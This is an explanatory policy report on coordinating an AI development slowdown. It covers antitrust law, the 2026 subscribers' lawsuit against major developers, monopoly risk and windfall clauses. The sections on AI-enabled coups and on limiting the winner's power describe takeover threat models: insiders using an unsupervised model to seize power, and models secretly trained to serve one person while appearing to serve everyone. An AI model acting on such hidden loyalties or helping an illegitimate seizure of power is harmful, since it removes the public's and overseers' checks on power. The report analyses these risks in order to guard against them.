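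| Release only models that meet agreed conditions | Moderate to high | The agreement can keep products off the market |
| Limit how fast capabilities grow | High | The agreement directly restricts what the companies develop |

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that sharing reports about AI incidents could be similar, but warns that discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation comes much closer to violating antitrust law.

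Sharing information through an intermediary can still create antitrust risk. The American Action Forum notes that the DOJ recently settled with Agri Stats, a company that circulates data among meat producers, after accusing it of helping them raise prices and cut output. An evaluator that told developers about one another's progress might face a similar accusation, which is another reason for an intermediary to report only whether a company has kept its promise.

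Companies can also misuse safety standards against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying immune from antitrust law. Frontier developers that wrote a safety test only they could afford to pass would likewise be suspected of trying to exclude competitors.

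In the scheme Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett show that the antitrust risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but much larger if the companies sign a collective agreement. Felstead argues that separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

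For a pause to work, companies need to commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these steps would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

### When a promise becomes an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down on its own for any reason, including that it saw a competitor do so. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), people who sue must allege facts that plausibly suggest the companies agreed to act alike, since similar conduct alone is not enough. In a 2026 case about publishers' dealings with Google, a judge wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", as Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports. That case did not involve a pact among competitors, but developers accused of colluding could make a similar argument.

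An agreement does not have to be a signed contract, however. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter naming all of them and asking each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. They largely did so, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, since each knew that the plan depended on the others joining. An essay that asks every leading developer to slow down, and that rival developers publicly approve within hours, somewhat resembles this. But the distributors changed their terms, whereas most of the AI companies had only endorsed the essay's idea.

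Conditional promises are harder to classify. "We will slow down if you do" sounds like an offer that a rival could accept by slowing down. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would stop a price war if its only major rival also held back. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law the FTC used, but the case shows that a conditional offer can carry legal risk even when it is made in public.

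In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic's research institute made a similar statement about AI, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic could reduce the legal risk by making clear that it would decide independently, using public evidence, and was not seeking anyone's consent. But this would also give its rivals less assurance about what it would do.

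OpenAI's charter has a related problem because it commits the company both to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to assist that rival. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that carrying out the commitment might therefore create an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

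### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government help.

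The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to the companies asking for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Conceding the second point is sensible because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would benefit them.

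The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed subscribers. Both look difficult to prove on the public evidence. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators, but a company can let evaluators in without slowing down, and Anthropic released a new model four days after the lawsuit began. Private messages between the companies could change that if the case gets far enough for the subscribers to see them.

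So far the reported dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November a judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

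In November, four non-profits asked a state court in San Francisco to bar the same companies, along with Meta, from developing or deploying new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. Such an order would raise no problem under Section 1, because the companies would be obeying a judge.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in the September essay, writing that the government should mediate between developers or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the lawsuit (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several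 weeks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

The two positions are less opposed than they seem. Companies can discuss incidents and tests under existing law, as OpenAI says, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to limit how fast they develop AI. A waiver covering only discussions would not remove that risk. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

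Regulators have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who runs the DOJ's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

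Kanter's reassurance leaves open whether an agreement to limit capability growth would count as legitimate safety work. Mondaq notes that he distinguished sharing information about threats from conduct that enforcers might regard as a cartel.

Clearer guidance has more support among antitrust experts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consults former senior enforcers from seven administrations for its series *The Prompt*. In the series, experts named the issues they most wanted the DOJ and FTC to address in new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Several began by asking the agencies to restore safe harbours, which describe conduct the agencies will not normally challenge. Experts also mentioned AI collaborations. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the views of the wider profession.

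### Legal ways to coordinate

New guidance would be the quickest way to reassure companies. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. One FTC commissioner said this left businesses "grasping in the dark" (quoted in CCIA, 2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and Woodward has said the government is considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. But guidance only describes how federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

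Companies can get more specific guidance by requesting a business review letter, in which the DOJ says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Two developers could submit the exact limit they propose, the evidence an intermediary would examine and what each would do after a breach. Preparing a request takes work, and a favourable reply would not stop private lawsuits either.

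Companies could also work through a standards body or a joint research venture. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act would suit a shared testing programme, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions tied to a demonstrated danger.

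Congress could exempt particular activities from antitrust law. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill with a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American models. The exemption, as NDTV Profit describes it, would not cover an agreed slowdown.

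Developers would be safest if the government imposed the limit itself. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. Official encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House accord, under which developers agreed to meet and develop standards, would therefore be a weak defence if they used those meetings to agree to slow down.

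No such law is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects its prospects to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

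### European law

American companies that sell AI in the European Union must also obey its competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. The last condition would be hard to meet if the agreement needed every frontier developer to join.

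The EU also has a special exemption for joint research. The rationale, quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that companies with complementary skills can bring better products to market sooner. The exemption therefore suits joint safety research much better than an agreement to delay products.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so the case shows that agreeing to hold back a technology can be enough to break EU competition law. But their aim was nearly the opposite of a safety pact's, since the technology they held back would have reduced harm to the public.

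### How much the law really prevents

For most safety work, the law makes companies cautious more than it stops them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, though only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit, but the companies also had trade secrets to protect. By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)), so they evidently could cooperate when they wanted to. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does most of its damage by preventing collaborations that nobody hears about, which is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

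Antitrust law is a real obstacle to an enforceable limit on capability growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlawful slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. They would lose $1.2 billion, which American courts would triple to $3.6 billion in damages. A 5% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $180 million, or about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer that feared a catastrophe could afford that risk. But a court could also cancel the agreement, and the Sherman Act allows prison sentences, though prosecutors would be unlikely to seek them over a public safety pact.

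Without an agreement, each developer could still promise to hold its models' progress below a stated rate, hire an evaluator and let that evaluator publish whether the developer had kept its promise. Its rivals could read the results and decide for themselves whether to slow down. This carries some legal risk if the companies plan it together, but much less than an agreement to slow down. It might be enough in an assurance game, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where only an agreement or a law could provide the necessary penalty for racing.

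## Would these arrangements prevent a monopoly over advanced AI or create one?

A slower race could still end with one company, government or small group controlling the most capable AI, and some of the arrangements that would slow the race would make that outcome more likely. Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown legally risky, but it also stops a few companies from deciding together who may compete with them.

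### How a lead could become permanent

If AI does much of the work of building better AI, a small lead can grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two groups on the same growth curve, with one, A, ahead of the other, B. As an invented example, suppose B is always six months behind A. If both double their capability every year, A stays 1.4 times as capable as B. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A year after B starts, A is twice as capable as B, and four and a half months later it is nearly five times as capable.

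Growth might not accelerate like this for long, because chips are scarce and experiments take time. B could also catch up by copying A's methods or stealing its model. But B learns little from a model that A uses only internally, so a leader that stops releasing its best work is harder to catch.

A leader could also buy up the computing power its rivals need, or win customers who then find it hard to switch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use a brief period of influence to shape regulation in its favour. For now, suppliers limit this. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceXAI, which both compete with it and could decline to renew its contracts.

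### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also use AI to seize political power without first dominating the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. If nobody oversees them, they could use it to gain power for themselves.

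A traditional coup needs many people, and any of them might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, a plot involving 100 people has a 37% chance of avoiding both, while a plot involving five has a 95% chance. If AI does the work of the other 95, far fewer people are in a position to stop the coup. Automated soldiers and police would remove another check, since human ones sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the threat could come from a foreign enemy, from the companies that build such forces or from leaders already in office.

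In their 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, then sell it to the army or the civil service.

Better control over AI does not remove this danger. An AI that obeys its owner is less likely to cause an accident, but it will also help with a coup if its owner asks, unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

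### Merging, joint projects and open release

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers race less when there are fewer of them. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival close to success would have this effect, because it would turn two leading projects into one. But the combined project would have most of the people and computing power that rivals could otherwise have used to keep it in check. The helper should therefore ask for seats on the leader's board, or a veto over how the leader uses its AI, before handing anything over, because that is when it has the most bargaining power.

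A national public project would end the rivalry between that country's companies. It would also give the strongest AI to a government that already commands an army and a police force, and it might alarm other countries into racing harder. A project shared by several governments could divide control among them. CERN, the European physics laboratory, does this by giving each member state one vote on its council.

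A shared AI project could require less agreement to stop work than to use the results. With five member governments, for instance, any two might be able to halt a training run, while any military or police use would need the consent of all five. Members could abuse this power to halt training, perhaps to help companies at home, but a needless delay is usually easier to recover from than a coup. The arrangement would not restrain developers outside the project.

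Unlike merging, openly releasing models spreads the technology but makes the race closer. The Hugging Face break-in showed one benefit of open release. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack, because Claude's safeguards restrict questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. If only closed models had existed, Hugging Face would have depended on a few developers for permission to investigate one of them. Open release is a weaker check on a leader with far more computing power, because that leader can run many more copies of a model than anyone who downloads it.

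### Two kinds of speed limit

A shared speed limit on AI development can preserve the leader's position or erode it, depending on what it restricts. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test, the follower's scores 80, and both gain 5 points a month. The follower is four months behind. If a limit holds both to 2 points a month, the gap is still 20 points, but the follower is now ten months behind. The leader has more time for safety work and is less likely to be overtaken.

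A ceiling, by contrast, lets the follower catch up. If nobody may exceed 110 before a certain date, the leader reaches the ceiling in two months and the follower in six, and then they are level. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. However, a ceiling produces a close race on the day it lifts. Regulators could reduce this problem by raising the ceiling in small steps, so that the first company to reach each new level gains little.

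Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. This wait is closer to a limit on growth. It would make a lead compound more slowly, but would not help followers catch up unless they were exempt.

Either kind of limit could create a monopoly if one developer cheated undetected, because its lead would compound while its rivals held back. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions, so a speed limit needs inspectors inside the companies.

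### Who checks a non-profit that wins?

OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit partly because they feared that one company would control AI. But the non-distribution constraint applies only to money, so the directors can still decide what the AI does.

The main outside check on those directors is a state attorney general, who needs information and a court that the non-profit will obey. Governments can still get information from AI developers. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that the FTC disclosed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to compel their executives to testify. A developer that had won the race might be much harder to compel.

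Employees are another check on a company's leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and forced the non-profit's board to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO. Staff could use the same threat against a leader who abused the company's power, but it would no longer work if the non-profit's AI could replace its researchers.

Several governments could each appoint one director to the board, or randomly selected citizens could hold a share with enough votes to overrule it. Either arrangement would make it harder for a few like-minded people to control the organisation, though the governments or citizens would need their own expert staff to follow what it was doing.

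### Sharing the winnings

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Under the clause, if the winner made enormous profits, it would give much of them to good causes. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make a race safer.

In their version, the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Let *w* measure how much a company dislikes giving the money away, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes each company's enmity from *e* to

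*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τ* × *w*)

Losing matters less because the winner keeps less and everyone gets some satisfaction from the donation. As before, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The table uses the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, and assumes *w* is 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Second company's expected payoff |
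|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Five-sixths | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The leader does better by promising to give away five-sixths of the prize because the promise makes it four times as likely to avoid a disaster. This works only if the leader does not object too strongly to the donation. In this example, it would refuse any such clause if *w* were above 0.8.

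Companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.5, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and nobody yet knows who is ahead. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, two companies would pledge the whole prize if *w* were at most about 0.42. Five companies would do so if *w* were at most about 0.67, because they expect so little from the race without the clause.

But a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity already takes full precautions, so signing the clause would cost it money without any benefit. The company most likely to achieve a monopoly therefore has the least reason to sign once it has pulled ahead. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has joined, so any one company can block it.

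They find that companies which sign early would rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, though the leader would like to weaken it. After the race, the winner no longer needs its rivals to hold back, and O'Keefe and colleagues warned that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Companies could reduce this problem by giving shares to an independent fund in advance, since taking back shares would be harder for the winner than breaking a promise about future profits.

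A developer that shares its winnings can still keep control of its AI. Suppose half the value of winning is the power to decide how the world uses advanced AI, and the winner can't donate that half. The winner can then pledge at most half the prize, and the leader's safety rises only to 0.40. Even a winner that paid its whole pledge would still decide what its AI did and for whom. For example, Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they have kept a majority of the shareholders' votes.

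### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

Critics in the United States and China accuse the leading companies of using safety to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said the companies were asking for barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", as The Indian Express reports. By October the Trump administration was calling their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Koenig. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit.

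Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, at its 2026 rate, while a company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half of its revenue.

The American Conservative suggests a further motive: leading developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another and could spend less if they all slowed down. It compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that railway cartels once sought so they could catch members who undercut the agreed price. The comparison is good because the checks that make a safety pact credible would also help hold a cartel together. An evaluator who reports only on safety and capability, not prices or customers, would be less useful to a cartel, but a slowdown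 would still make customers wait longer for better models.

AI Central makes a similar complaint about the White House accord. The signatories accepted that its terms might one day become law, so they may have written rules that they already follow but that smaller developers would need new departments to meet. The accord itself is too weak to keep many competitors out, so the complaint would be stronger against a stricter law drafted by the same companies.

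In China, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, as saying the leaders want to turn short-term advantages into "lasting institutional barriers". An editorial in the same newspaper accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily compared the companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

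Both newspapers are state-run, and China's developers would gain if American ones slowed down alone. But Amodei does want to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on selling chips to China, which would help preserve America's lead. Global Times presents China's open models as the alternative to an American monopoly, and reports that they account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. That figure shows how widely people use them, but it is weak evidence of whether they could match the strongest closed systems.

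Mynavi News reports that Amodei's main reply is that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Limiting the rules in this way would spare most start-ups, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders. The American Conservative notes that Gerard Swope, who ran General Electric during the Great Depression, exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from his plan to organise industry into price-supporting associations.

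Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. The position on liability is the better evidence of good faith, because a company that mainly wanted protection would ask for immunity from lawsuits. The position on state law is in tension with Anthropic's own draft bill, which would override parts of state law.

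Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest and points out that he was calling for safety regulation long before he could bring it about. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, concedes that regulation can protect large companies, but asks whether the release of a dangerous model should depend on its developer's own judgement. Boeing, by comparison, is not allowed to decide alone whether its aircraft are safe to fly.

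Companies' motives for requesting a rule don't show whether the rule is good, because the same rule can both prevent a catastrophe and protect those companies from competition. Legislators could reduce that protection by paying for newcomers' safety tests, keeping the leading companies from controlling the body that sets the standards, and making the rules expire unless a later vote renews them.

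Some critics think pacing does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban that held everywhere would remove the incentive to race and the risk that the winner gains a monopoly, but it would have to cover every country. Amodei rejects even a pause partly because developers elsewhere could continue the race.

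### Promises that limit the winner's power

Most commitments that developers have made concern accidents and misuse by outsiders. Preventing a takeover from within a company requires commitments about its own leaders.

The scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* begins with secret internal use. A developer could record who uses its strongest model, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and let someone who does not answer to the chief executive read the records. Security measures alone might make matters worse. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require its most sensitive training and use of models to run on tightly restricted computers. This makes theft harder, but it also lets fewer people see what the model is doing.

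A company can also limit what its chief executive may order. It could require two senior people from different departments to approve any change to a model's loyalties or safeguards. It could also train the model to refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. This safeguard is valuable as long as nobody can secretly train a version without it, so outside evaluators would need to check the models staff use internally as well as those on sale.

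Outside access would keep insiders from being the only people with the strongest AI. A developer could let courts, legislatures and independent researchers use its best model under supervision. It could withdraw that access later, which it could not do if it had published the weights. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models lowers the risk of misuse by the public, but it also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do if the company keeps using those models itself.

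Evaluators inside a company may not be independent enough to check its leaders. Karpf expects their salaries either to depend on the industry's funders or to be so much lower than those of the staff around them that they eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

Finally, a board or trust needs the power to block a misuse of AI before it happens, because dismissing the chief executive afterwards may have no effect. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but people plotting to seize power would not need to release the model. Anthropic's trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, but a board committee must approve that nominee. A stronger arrangement would give an outside body one of the digital keys needed to run the most capable model, so that the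 chief executive could not use the model without that body's consent.

### Which designs reduce both dangers

| Arrangement | Pressure to hurry | Risk of monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with or assisting the leader | Falls | Rises, unless the helpers keep a veto |
| One government's project | Falls at home, may rise abroad | Rises |
| A project shared by several governments | Falls among members | Falls if no member can use the AI alone |
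| Open release | Rises | Falls, mostly for those with enough computing power |
| A limit on the rate of growth | Falls if inspectors can detect cheating | The lead lasts but compounds more slowly |
| A ceiling that rises in small steps | Falls if inspectors can detect cheating | Falls, because followers catch up |
| Non-profit control | May fall a little | Hardly changes without outside directors |
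| A windfall clause | Falls if everyone signs early | Hardly changes |
| Limits on internal use and on leaders' orders | May fall, if rivals trust the limits | Falls |

A shared project with divided control and a ceiling that rises in steps could each reduce both dangers. Both would need governments to cooperate and companies to give inspectors far more access than any company has yet given. Mergers and open release mostly reduce one danger but increase the other.

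Limits on a winner's power are the most practical first step, because a company can adopt them alone without slowing down. They may also ease the race, because each developer's enmity is partly fear of what a rival would do with unchecked power. Losing to a rival that had credibly given up that power would be less dangerous.
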